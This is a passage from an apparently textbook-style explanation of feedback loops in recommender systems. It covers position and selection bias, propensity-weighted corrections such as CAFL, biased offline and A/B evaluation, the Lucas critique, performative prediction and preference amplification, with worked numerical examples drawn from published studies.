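The site then has to list the items in some order, and users pay more attention to the top of a list. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates the observed effect of rank n on click rates by n^(−0.8). By this formula, the second item gets 57 per cent as much attention as the first, and the fifth gets 28 per cent. Suppose two items are equally good, and half of all users would click either one if they noticed it. If everyone notices the first position, the item there has a click rate of 50 per cent, and the item in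 fifth position has a click rate of 14 per cent.

A model that predicts clicks from the item alone leaves the effect of position in the error term. The old model's scores determined the position, so the item is related to the error, and the new model will probably keep the old order. Adding position as an input helps only if the site sometimes changes the order. If the same item always comes first, the data cannot separate its appeal from the advantage of its position.

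The site also has to decide how to treat items a user never saw. In the next example, it has 1,000 users and showed item A to 900 and item B to the other 100.

| Item | Displays | Clicks | Click rate if unseen means missing | Click rate if unseen means disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 180 | 20 per cent | 18 per cent |
| B | 100 | 30 | 30 per cent | 3 per cent |

If the site counts unseen items as disliked, A looks six times as good as B, mainly because the old model showed A nine times as often. The measured outcome then includes whether the user saw the item. If the site leaves unseen items out, B looks better, which is correct if the 100 users who saw B were typical. But if the old model picked those users using information that the new model lacks, the new model can overrate B, just as the bank's model overrated applicants.

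### Simulated users

Chaney and colleagues simulated this cycle to study how repeated retraining affects users. The simulation had 100 users, and ten new items arrived in each period. Each user had 20 preferences and each item 20 attributes, and an item's value to a user depended on how well the two lists matched. Users consumed one item per period and never repeated one. They chose the item with the highest score, calculated by multiplying the value they expected from it by a weight for its rank. On average, they expected 98 per cent of an item's true value, but rank could still change their choice. They would choose an item worth 0.5 at the top of the list over one worth 0.8 in second place, because the second-place weight of 0.57 reduced the latter's score to 0.46.

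The simulation compared four recommenders. The first listed the most popular items, the second matched items' attributes to each user's learned preferences (content filtering), and the third relied on what a user's friends had consumed (social filtering). The fourth used matrix factorisation, which infers a short list of numbers for each user and item from past consumption, then predicts from how well the lists match. For comparison, the simulation also included a random order and an ideal order based on the true values.

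Chaney and colleagues measured the similarity of two users' histories with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users had consumed divided by the number at least one had consumed. If two users have each consumed ten items and five are the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, so they reported how much the overlap differed from the overlap under the ideal order.

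In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 periods. Similar users then became slightly more alike than under the ideal order, but later returned to the ideal level. In the other, the recommenders started after ten periods and then retrained every period. All except the random recommender made users more alike than under the ideal order, and the excess kept growing without a corresponding gain in value. Among randomly paired users, the popularity recommender increased overlap the most and content filtering the least. Users who got less value relative to the ideal tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour.

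These results do not isolate the effect of retraining. The version with repeated retraining also started with a fifth as much data from before the recommenders were active, which may explain part of the difference. A better comparison would be with the same recommender trained on data it had not influenced.

In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) compared a matrix-factorisation model trained on responses to its own recommendations with one trained on responses to randomly chosen items. Both models recommended the items they rated highest, so any difference between them was due to the training data. In a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the model trained on random data gave different users more similar recommendations than the other model did. A second simulation, based on MovieLens film ratings, produced the opposite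 result. Similar recommendations therefore do not prove that there is a feedback problem, because a model can also treat different users alike for other reasons, such as describing each user with only a few numbers.

More recent simulations use data from real customers. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retraining them every month. Each time a simulated user picked an item, there was a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, that the item came from the recommender's list of 20. Otherwise the user chose without the recommender. One of the recommenders, BPR, learns by contrasting items a user has consumed with items the user hasn't, so it partly treats unseen items as disliked.

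On the Amazon data, stronger reliance on recommendations generally concentrated purchases on fewer products. Barlacchi and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and approaches 1 if a single item gets all the sales. With the SpectralCF recommender, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. The overlap between users more than doubled with three of the recommenders. On the Last.fm data, the overlap never rose by more than about 15 per cent, and it fell slightly with ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user already knows.

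Barlacchi and colleagues also used a Gini coefficient to measure how evenly each user spread their consumption over the items they had tried. In most cases, users who relied fully on recommendations ended the two years with a more even spread than those who ignored them. But within each run the spread became less even from month to month, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop erodes individual diversity.

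The simulation does not establish this, because the decline occurred at every adoption rate, including zero, where no user followed the recommendations. A more likely cause is how the simulated users chose on their own. They drew 40 per cent of the candidates from the most popular items and another 40 per cent from the items they had consumed most, which could narrow their consumption without any recommender.

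All three studies found that recommenders can make users more alike. The effect depends on the algorithm and the data, so the studies do not show that a recommender that learns from its own recommendations always makes users more alike. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, matrix factorisation and content filtering made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items. On the Amazon data, SpectralCF favoured the most popular products, while ItemKNN also increased sales of less popular ones.

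### How many clicks a recommendation causes

Field experiments on diversity also conflict. Barlacchi and colleagues cite some in which recommendations broadened what individuals consumed but concentrated total demand, and others in which recommendations narrowed individual choices. Clicks alone also don't show how much recommendations change behaviour, because a customer who looks at a tent and clicks on a recommended sleeping bag might have searched for one anyway. A model that learns from such clicks can score well by predicting what customers would have found without it.

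In 2015 Amit Sharma, Jake Hofman and Duncan Watts estimated how many of these clicks the recommendations caused, using nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people on Amazon. They looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped, such as after a media mention, while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed the same. The jump serves as an instrument because it exposes more people to the recommendation without a general rise in demand for the recommended product.

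Suppose the tent's page normally has 1,000 visitors a day, and 100 of them, or 10 per cent, click on the recommended sleeping bag. One day the tent appears on television, the page gets 5,000 visitors, and 200 click on the sleeping bag. The 4,000 extra visitors account for 100 of those clicks, or 2.5 per cent. If the recommendation affects the usual visitors in the same way, it causes only a quarter of their clicks, and the other three quarters would have happened anyway.

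Sharma and colleagues estimated that, across more than 4,000 products with such jumps, at least 75 per cent of the recommendation clicks would probably have occurred without the recommendations. They cautioned against extending this figure to other products and sites. The estimate may also understate the effect of recommendations on regular visitors, because people who arrive after a television mention may be less interested in buying. Still, a site that counts every recommendation click as a gain is likely to overstate its recommender's contribution.

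Randomly chosen items give more direct evidence about taste. A dataset from Yahoo's music service contains ratings that users gave songs during normal use. Of those users, 5,400 also rated ten songs each that Yahoo picked at random. The random songs received the lowest rating much more often than the others. In 2016 Tobias Schnabel and colleagues trained matrix-factorisation models on the ordinary ratings and tested them on the random ones. Inverse propensity weighting made the predictions considerably more accurate. The test shows that models can learn the wrong tastes from selected ratings, but it doesn't separate the service's influence on which songs were rated from the users' own choices, and it covers only one round of training.

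### Adjusting for the system's own predictions

Krauth and colleagues propose the causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), a correction for many rounds of training. A user's tastes influence last week's ratings, which shape the model's predictions and, through them, this week's recommendations. The same tastes also influence how the user rates those recommendations. The item shown is therefore endogenous, because tastes affect both which item is shown and how the user rates it.

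However, tastes affect the recommendations only through the model's predictions. Once the predictions are fixed, the system's random draw determines what a user sees, and the draw is unrelated to the user's tastes. Krauth and colleagues conclude that it is enough to adjust for the predictions. In Pearl's notation, with a for the recommendation, r for the rating and m for the model's predictions at the time,

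P(r | do(a)) = Σ P(r | a, m) P(m),

where the sum runs over all the predictions that the model could have made. Nobody needs to know the true tastes, and the system already has its own predictions.

CAFL trains the usual model but gives more weight to ratings of items that the system was unlikely to show. Ordinary inverse propensity weights do not work if the system never recommends an item to the same user twice, because the probability of showing that user the item is zero after its first appearance. CAFL therefore assumes that the user would have given the same rating, on average, at any later date, so one early rating can replace the later ones that the system could not collect.

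For a system that shows one item to one user at a time, let K be the number of possible pairs of user and item. If a pair appeared at step s with probability p, its weight at step t is

K/(K − s) × [t − s + (K − t)/(K − s + 1) × 1/p].

With ten users and ten items, K is 100. Suppose the system has made ten recommendations, and take the fifth. If the system had picked it at random from the 96 remaining pairs, p would be 1/96 and the weight 100. Every other recommendation would also have a weight of 100 if the system always picked at random. If the system favoured the fifth pair and showed it with probability 0.05, the weight is 25. If the system was unlikely to show the pair, with probability 0.002, the weight is 499. The weighted data therefore resemble what random recommendations would have produced.

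In both of Krauth and colleagues' simulations, CAFL predicted ratings of randomly chosen items more accurately than the uncorrected model, but in most cases less accurately than the model trained on random data. CAFL made recommendations less similar in the simulation based on film ratings and more similar in the version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation. Both changes brought similarity closer to the result for random data, as a correction for feedback should.

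In a third test, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, Krauth and colleagues compared CAFL with earlier corrections.

| Correction | Mean squared error of predicted ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
| Weights based on an item's popularity | 1.99 |
| Poisson factorisation, a different model of the ratings | 1.95 |
| Weights that take account of the order of past recommendations | 1.90 |
| CAFL | 1.82 |

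CAFL reduced the error by 9 per cent, but the simulated system explored far more than a commercial one would. After the first round, each of a user's 100 top-ranked items was ten times as likely to appear as any of the other 900, so those 900 made up nearly half of all recommendations. A site that rarely shows anything outside its top 100 would have much larger weights, and its estimates would be less stable.

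CAFL also assumes that users' tastes do not change and that every pair of user and item had some chance of appearing at some date. The method therefore handles items that are temporarily unavailable, but not items that the system never considers for a user. Matrix factorisation has to extrapolate ratings for those items. If the site never shows horror films to a group of users, the model predicts their ratings of horror films from other users with similar histories, and nothing in the log can confirm that the two groups have similar tastes in horror.

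The method also assumes that recommending one item does not affect the response to another in the same round. On a real list, an attractive item at the top can take clicks from those below it. The adjustment also fails if, besides the predictions and the random draw, something related to taste affects what enters the data. For example, users may find items by searching or rate only the films they feel strongly about.

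### Why offline tests favour similar models

Before a company tries a new model on users, it usually tests the model on old data. It sets aside some recorded clicks, trains the model on the rest and checks how often the model ranks the clicked items highly. Users can only click on recommendations they saw, so a new model gets most of its score by recommending what the old one recommended.

In the example with 1,000 users, the log contains 180 clicks on A and 30 on B. A model that recommends A to everyone correctly predicts 86 per cent of these clicks, and a model that recommends B to everyone predicts 14 per cent. If the users who saw each item were typical, recommending B to all 1,000 users would get 300 clicks, and recommending A would get 200. The test counts unseen items as disliked, so it cannot detect the error in a model that does the same.

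A better method, called replay, calculates the click rate only on the displays where the new model would have shown the same item as the old system. It gives 20 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B. These figures are unbiased if the old system chose items at random. Otherwise the company has to weight the displays by their propensities.

Even then, models that resemble the old one have an advantage, because the log contains more data on the recommendations they would make. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points for A's click rate and 4.6 for B's. The ten-point difference is only about twice its standard error, so a company that requires strong evidence before changing its model might keep A.

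Chaney and colleagues warn that this also affects published research. Many studies test their models on public data from MovieLens, which recommends films by collaborative filtering. Other collaborative filtering models, such as matrix factorisation, will probably do well on these data. The Chinese review site Douban shows users how popular items are, so its data should favour models that take popularity into account. Chaney and colleagues argue that researchers could, even unintentionally, pick a dataset that suits their model, but do not measure how much such choices have affected published results.

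### A/B tests with pooled data

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user to one of two algorithms and compares the results. The comparison can be wrong despite the random assignment if both algorithms keep training on all users' clicks during the test, because each algorithm then affects the other's results.

In the earlier example, the site had a familiar item with a click rate of 0.5 and a new one with a click rate of 0.6. Its greedy rule averaged 0.533 clicks per user in the long run because it often stopped showing the new item. An ε-greedy rule that picks an item at random for 10 per cent of users would average 0.595, because in the long run it identifies the better item and shows the familiar one to only 5 per cent of users.

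The site now compares the two rules in an A/B test and pools the data. Clicks from the exploring group correct the greedy rule's estimate for the new item whenever it is too low. The greedy rule ends up showing the new item to all of its users, without losing clicks to exploration.

| Rule | Long-run click rate if everyone gets it | Long-run click rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.533 | 0.600 |
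| Exploring | 0.595 | 0.595 |

The greedy rule scores 0.005 higher in the test, although the exploring rule is better by 0.062. If the site adopts the greedy rule for everyone, it loses the exploration that raised that rule's test score.

In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove that such reversals occur for whole classes of algorithms. In their model, two users arrive in each of T rounds, one for each algorithm, and both algorithms learn from both rewards. The greedy algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T when it runs alone, but stays below a constant when it shares data with a standard ε-greedy or upper-confidence-bound algorithm. The other algorithm still explores, so its regret grows with log T. The greedy algorithm therefore looks better in the test by an amount that grows with log T, although it is worse when each algorithm runs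 alone, by an amount that grows with T.

The greedy algorithm gets enough help if the other algorithm almost certainly pulls the best arm more than 4 log T / Δ² times, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap between the best arm and the second best. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, that is only about 5,500 pulls.

Sharing data doesn't always reverse the result. Li and colleagues also studied algorithms that do badly because they explore too much. Excessive exploration lowers their performance in the test as well as when they run alone, so the test picks the right winner and gets the order of magnitude of the difference right. Li and colleagues infer that, in general, the test is misleading if the worse algorithm explores too little, but not if it explores too much. Their proofs cover particular families of algorithms, so the pattern is less certain for the large neural networks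 that many platforms use.

### Separating the data

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this problem symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They point out that a test should include the effect of an algorithm's data on its own later performance, since that effect will remain after launch, but exclude the data's effect on the competing algorithm.

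Three test designs separate the algorithms in different ways. A data-diverted test trains each algorithm only on data from its own users. A cluster-randomised test assigns each group of similar users, such as those in one country, to a single algorithm. A user-corpus co-diverted test splits both the users and the items in half, and each half of the users sees only its own half of the items.

A simplified version of their model shows the limits of each design. Suppose a new algorithm's experiments reduce viewing by 1 minute per user. Learning from a full set of the new algorithm's data adds 3 minutes per user for either algorithm, while a full set of the old algorithm's data adds 1 minute. Half of the users get each algorithm. In the clustered test, 20 per cent of what an algorithm learns about a user comes from other clusters.

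| Design | Minutes gained from data, new algorithm | Minutes gained from data, old algorithm | Measured effect of the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm for everyone (the true effect) | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| Pooled data | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Data-diverted | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cluster-randomised | 2.8 | 1.2 | +0.6 |

With pooled data, both algorithms benefit equally from the experiments, so the test measures only the losses the experiments cause. Diverting the data stops the old algorithm from benefiting, but each algorithm then has only half as much data as it would after a launch. This hurts the new algorithm more because its data are more useful. Co-diversion has the same weakness, and another if one algorithm benefits more than the other from a larger catalogue. Clustering comes closest here because the assumed clusters are good. If the algorithms learned as much across clusters as within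 them, most of this advantage would disappear.

Diverted data is even less reliable when the treatment group is small. If 1 per cent of users get the new algorithm, it learns from only 1 per cent of the data, while the algorithm it is compared with learns from 99 per cent. A company can instead compare two groups of equal size and leave out all other users. The algorithms then have equal amounts of data, but less than either would have after a launch.

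Brennan and colleagues used simulations to compare an ideal recommender, a random one and two forms of collaborative filtering. In the worst cases, pooling the data made an algorithm's take-up rate, the share of periods in which users accepted an item, look nearly ten times as high as it was. All three designs reduced this bias. In the main comparison, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least, but the ranking depended on the algorithms and on how strongly users followed recommendations. Clustering also gave less precise estimates, but it did not introduce an error in the opposite direction. The other two designs could do so by leaving the algorithms with too little data or too few items.

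Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the bias on a commercial platform with millions of users. A test there gave more prominence to recently published content in some countries, which accounted for about a quarter of the traffic. Viewing of such content also rose in countries where nothing had changed, and it rose more where users' viewing overlapped heavily with that in the treated countries. Among the treated countries, overlap with other treated countries made almost no difference. This pattern would be expected if clicks on new content in the treated countries led the shared model to recommend it elsewhere. But the analysis compares countries before and during the test, and countries that watch similar content may also have followed similar trends for other reasons. Brennan and colleagues do not regard it as fully rigorous evidence.

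### Weighting the data and watching the ramp-up

Separate training is expensive for a company that runs many tests at once, because each test would need its own copies of the models. Nian Si has proposed keeping the pooled data but weighting them differently for each algorithm. An algorithm then learns little from a display that it probably would not have produced.

One simple way to do this is to divide an algorithm's probability of showing an item by the average probability for both groups. Suppose the greedy rule has dropped the new item, while the exploring rule still shows it to 5 per cent of its users. If the groups are the same size, the average is 2.5 per cent. A click on the new item then has a weight of 0 for the greedy rule and 2 for the exploring rule. The greedy rule no longer learns from the other group's experiments, so it performs as badly in the test as it would on its own.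 Brennan and colleagues note that the company has to estimate the probability that each algorithm would recommend each item, which may be difficult.

A company could also freeze both models during the test. Neither would then learn from the other's data, and the test would fairly compare the models as they are now, but it would not show which algorithm learns better. The company could instead switch the whole site back and forth between the algorithms, but demand changes over time, and a user may buy something today because of what the other algorithm recommended yesterday. The company would also have to keep the data from each algorithm's periods out of the other's training.

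Li and colleagues suggest a check that needs no separate training. Companies usually launch a new algorithm in stages, for example to 10, 50 and then 90 per cent of users. If the algorithm that looks better really is better, the site's overall results should improve as more users get it. If the results get worse, that algorithm may have been relying on the other one's exploration.

This warning can come late. In the example, the greedy group has a click rate of 0.600 and the exploring group 0.595 while the exploring group is large enough to correct the greedy rule's mistakes. Moving users to the greedy rule therefore raises the overall click rate at first. The rate falls only when so few users remain in the exploring group that the site takes a long time to rediscover good items. A company using this check has to keep the last stages running until new items have arrived and some of them have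 had an unlucky start.

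## When people change in response to the system

Random displays, weighting and separate training data can help a company learn only how users respond under the policies it has already run. If users behave differently once the policy changes, super exogeneity fails, and the log describes their old behaviour even if it has no other flaw.

### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into this problem when they used models fitted to past data to compare government policies. Many of these models contained a Phillips curve, a relation in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. Governments could infer from it that accepting higher inflation would create jobs.

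In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that econometric models estimated under one policy were unreliable for predicting the effects of another. People decide how much to hire, work and save partly based on what they expect the government to do, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". *Lucas Critique*, an encyclopedia article, traces the error to the assumption that estimated parameters stay the same when policy changes.

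Suppose that, in per cent,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

A regression on data from a period when people expected 2 per cent inflation gives unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. A government might conclude that raising inflation from 2 to 6 per cent would permanently cut unemployment from 5 to 3 per cent. The policy works until people come to expect 6 per cent inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5 per cent, and the equation becomes unemployment = 8 − 0.5 × inflation. The slope was right, but the intercept depended on expected inflation, which the policy changed.

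The equation that includes expected inflation holds under both policies. Lucas therefore wanted economists to model how people make decisions, not just what they had done. Ericsson and colleagues discuss the critique alongside super exogeneity, which turns it into the question of whether a particular relation stays the same under a particular change of policy. The same question applies when a recommender starts to favour long videos because they hold viewers' attention. If creators respond by padding short videos, length will predict attention less well than before.

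### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can have the same effect as a new policy if people act on it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts were bound to fail for this reason. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the 1954 argument with a graph. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its curve must meet the line on which outcome and forecast are equal, so at least one forecast would come true if published.

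Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, which founded this line of research. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank may charge a higher interest rate to an applicant who seems likely to default, and the higher payments then make default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Standard theory assumes this distribution is the same for every θ. Patty and Penn (2023) use the broader term "algorithmic endogeneity" in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*.

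In the simplest case, a model predicts θ and the average outcome is μ + εθ, where ε is now the strength of the response, not an error term. Suppose the video site predicts how many minutes users will spend on a new series and promotes it more when the prediction is higher. With μ = 10 and ε = 0.5, retraining goes as follows.

| Prediction in use | Average minutes watched |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15 |
| 15 | 17.5 |
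| 17.5 | 18.75 |
| 18.75 | 19.4 |
| 20 (limit) | 20 |

The predictions converge to μ/(1 − ε), the value at which a prediction leads to an outcome that matches it. The algebra was the same for the delivery platform with gamed ratings, but there the recorded reward was higher than the true reward, so the final estimate was wrong. Here users really do watch for 20 minutes, so the final prediction is correct, though it helped to cause that behavior.

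Forecasts are self-defeating when ε is negative. If an app predicts a long delay on a road, some drivers avoid the road, which shortens the delay. With μ = 30 and ε = −0.5, the predictions go from 30 minutes to 15, 22.5 and 18.75, and settle at 20. If ε is below −1, the swings grow, as they do in Pollock's cobweb when farmers respond too strongly to last season's price.

### When retraining converges

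Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for models with many parameters. Their condition involves three numbers:

- ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. It is the largest distance between two distributions D(θ) and D(θ′), relative to the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is how far one would have to shift the data, on average, to turn one into the other.
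- β limits how much the gradient of the loss, the function that training minimizes, changes when a data point moves.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the limit by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if ε < γ/β. The video site minimizes squared error, for which β and γ are equal, so its retraining converges if ε is below 1. Ten rounds leave at most 0.1 per cent of the initial distance if ε is 0.5, and at most 35 per cent if ε is 0.9. With limited data, retraining gets close to the limit, but random error keeps it from settling exactly there.

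Retraining can fail to converge when people's treatment changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a school gives extra help to pupils whose predicted risk of dropping out is at least 30 per cent. In one group, 40 per cent drop out without help and 20 per cent with it. The first model predicts 40 per cent, so the group gets help and 20 per cent drop out. The retrained model predicts 20 per cent, so the school withdraws the help and the rate returns to 40 per cent. The predictions alternate forever because no prediction matches the dropout rate it produces. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind. They also show that if the loss function has no minimum curvature, retraining can alternate between two values however weakly people respond to the predictions.

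### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. They call it performatively optimal if no other model has a smaller error when each is tested on the data it produces. Their example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction shows that stable and optimal models can differ.

Suppose half the video site's users are fans of a series, and the site predicts who will finish it. Without any influence from the predictions, 70 per cent of fans and 30 per cent of other users would finish. The site promotes the series to likely finishers and hides it from the rest. This raises the actual finishing rate by 2 points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50 per cent, and lowers it by 2 points for every 10 points the prediction is below.

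| Model | Prediction for fans | Fans who finish | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70 per cent | 74 per cent | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75 per cent | 75 per cent | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83 per cent | 77 per cent | 0.183 |

The optimal model's predictions are too extreme, so they are further from the actual rates than the stable model's. But they lead more fans to finish and more other users to give up, which makes each group easier to predict. If the rates start at a distance μ from one half, here 0.2, the stable model's predictions are μ/(1 − ε) from one half and the optimal model's are μ/(1 − 2ε). The same formulas gave the bonus levels of 0.357 and 0.625 on the delivery platform.

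Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which improves predictions for the current data, from steering, which changes the data so that it is easier to predict. An offline test cannot detect the gain from steering. On data collected under the stable model, the optimal model has an error of 0.194, against 0.188 for the stable one, so a company would probably reject the optimal model.

When the response is weak, the two models differ little. Perdomo and colleagues prove that their parameters are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the viewing-time example, the two models are the same as long as the spread of viewing times doesn't depend on the prediction.

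### Accurate predictions and bad outcomes

A prediction can be stable or optimal whether or not the outcome is good for anyone. Suppose 6 per cent of a bank's borrowers would default at its lowest interest rate, and every point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add half a point to actual defaults. Retraining ends with a prediction of 12 per cent, and 12 per cent of borrowers default. The bank's forecast is correct, but its own pricing caused half of the defaults. The school's first prediction, by contrast, was 20 points too high because it led to pupils getting the help they needed.

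More demanding tests of accuracy do not solve this problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, which roughly means that no efficient test from a chosen class can tell the two apart.

The data may not even show that the model has any influence. At the stable point, the video site predicts 20 minutes and observes 20 minutes, which fits μ = 10 and ε = 0.5 but also μ = 20 and ε = 0. To distinguish the two cases, the site could treat randomly chosen users as if the prediction were 22. If their average rises to 21, ε is 0.5.

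Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recommend recording each prediction and using it as an input when modelling the outcome. If the predictions vary randomly, an analyst can separate their effect on the outcome from the effect of the user's features. This may be impossible if the predictions are a smooth, fixed function of those features. Even when the analyst can separate the two effects, someone still has to decide which outcome is better.

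### Ratings that follow the displayed prediction

A small performative effect appears when a site shows users a predicted rating before asking for their own. In 2003 Dan Cosley and colleagues asked MovieLens users to rate films again, and showed artificially raised or lowered predictions beside some of them. The new ratings moved towards the displayed predictions. In laboratory experiments published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found that the shift was roughly proportional to the change in the displayed rating.

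A recommender is supposed to influence what people choose, but developers commonly treat the ratings people give afterwards as an independent check on its predictions. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) argue that people's changes in response to the system undermine this assumption.

The harm this does depends on what the site displays. Suppose a user would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but moves 30 per cent of the way towards any prediction the site shows. If the site shows 4 stars, the user gives 3.3, so the prediction seems to be off by 0.7 stars when it is off by 1. If the site retrains on ratings from similar users, its next predictions are 3.3, 3.09 and 3.03, so the error shrinks.

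But if the site always displays half a star more than it predicts, perhaps to encourage viewing, the predictions settle at about 3.2 and the bias remains. A site can avoid both problems by collecting some ratings from users who have not seen a prediction.

The number the site displays may change only the rating that users report, which would be a measurement problem, or it may change how much they enjoy the film, in which case their higher ratings are accurate. It is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

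### Interests that run to extremes

A displayed number may affect one rating, but repeated recommendations could change what people like. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in an item as a number, positive if the user likes it and negative if not. They call the process degenerate if interest can move arbitrarily far from where it started.

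In their simplest model, each display changes an interest of m to

(1 + k)m + b.

If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is positive, interest moves away from that value exponentially, unless it starts exactly there. With b = 0 and k = 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten displays and 117 after fifty. With k = −0.1, it shrinks towards zero. As with retraining, the process settles if each step multiplies the distance from the resting point by a factor between −1 and 1.

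Jiang and colleagues also allow for chance. They prove that extremes will eventually occur under very mild conditions, essentially that interest can always rise when it is high and fall when it is low. This result is weaker than it sounds because it also covers a user whose interest keeps returning to a normal level but is subject to random shocks drawn from a bell curve, where even very unlikely shocks eventually occur.

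For interest to go to an extreme and stay there, they add two conditions. Each change in interest must be no larger than some maximum, and on average high interest must keep rising, and low interest keep falling, by at least some fixed amount. A user who gets tired of an item doesn't meet the second condition.

They then simulated a user and 100 items, with the recommender showing five items at each of 5,000 steps. A click raised the user's interest in an item by a fixed amount, and a display without a click lowered it by the same amount. All the recommenders except a random one quickly narrowed their selections to the five items whose interest grew fastest. Two bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, pushed interests to extremes more slowly than recommenders that were given the user's exact interests, and random recommendations did so most slowly.

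Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item must go to an extreme in this simulation. But they drew the size of the change at random from −0.01 to 0.01, so for about half the items a click reduces interest. Interest in those items tends to return to the middle, so the paper's theorem does not apply. Even for the items in which interest changes fastest, moving from a click rate of 50 per cent to 99 per cent takes at least 460 displays. A person could plausibly be shown a category such as political news that many times, but not a single article.

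A large amount of randomness in the recommendations slowed the drift in users' interests, but a small amount sped it up by revealing items to which the user would become more attached. Limiting how often each item appears would stop the drift, provided the catalogue grows fast enough. A system that fills five places per visit and shows each item at most ten times needs a new item every second visit. In the simulations with a growing catalogue, the drift stopped with fewer new items under the random recommender and UCB than under Thompson sampling. Recommenders with access to the user's interests kept pushing those interests to extremes at every growth rate tested.

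### Amplification in a matrix-factorisation system

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) point out that this model treats items as unrelated. In a real recommender, a click on one thriller raises the scores of other thrillers. Their model uses matrix factorisation to score each item for a user, then converts the score into a predicted click rate.

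Kalimeris and colleagues assume that users have slightly stronger preferences than the system predicts. If the system predicts a click rate above one half, the true rate is a little higher, and if it predicts one below one half, the true rate is a little lower. When the system corrects its estimate, the true rate moves further from one half. Provided the items vary in every respect that the system measures, the predicted and true rates agree only when the system predicts one half for every item. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, from any other starting point, the predictions move away from this equilibrium.

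With this formula and medium user sensitivity, if a system fully corrects its estimate each time, its predicted rate for one item rises from 73 per cent to 85, 86, 87 and then 88 per cent. Interest never stops growing, but does so very slowly after the first correction because the formula makes people with firm opinions hard to influence.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that users stay ahead of the system. These users have no underlying taste, like the μ in the viewing example, to pull their interests back. If they did, and they responded only moderately to recommendations, their interests could grow stronger but eventually level off.

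In simulations based on MovieLens and Yahoo data, preferences diverged fastest for the most sensitive users. Systems that concentrated on the highest-scoring items narrowed their recommendations faster. In another simulation, content that made up only 0.1 per cent of the catalogue became steadily more likely to reach a user inclined to like it. Updating the user's profile more slowly reduced these effects.

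Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook. They selected users for whom more than a quarter of the videos recommended over a week were likely to contain borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. A control group of the same size got the usual recommendations. Over three weeks, the treated users saw less and less of this content relative to the control group, and their interactions with videos in general rose by up to 2 per cent.

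The experiment shows that the company could reduce exposure without losing engagement, but it does not show that recommendations had changed anyone's tastes. Lowering a video's score makes it appear less often even if tastes are fixed. Fewer displays also produce fewer clicks, which could lead the system to recommend that content even less.

### Evidence from real users

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss performative power, the largest average change in people's data or behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. Estimating it requires evidence of what people would have done under a different algorithm, which ordinary logs rarely provide.

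Older studies disagree about how much recommendation algorithms narrow what people see. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of MovieLens in which both the recommendations and the films people watched became less varied over time. They also cite research on Facebook in which users' own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers, and several studies of online news that found little sign of them.

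Recent experiments give more direct evidence on political attitudes. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they gave some participants balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. Even large changes to the recommendations had limited effects on participants' policy views.

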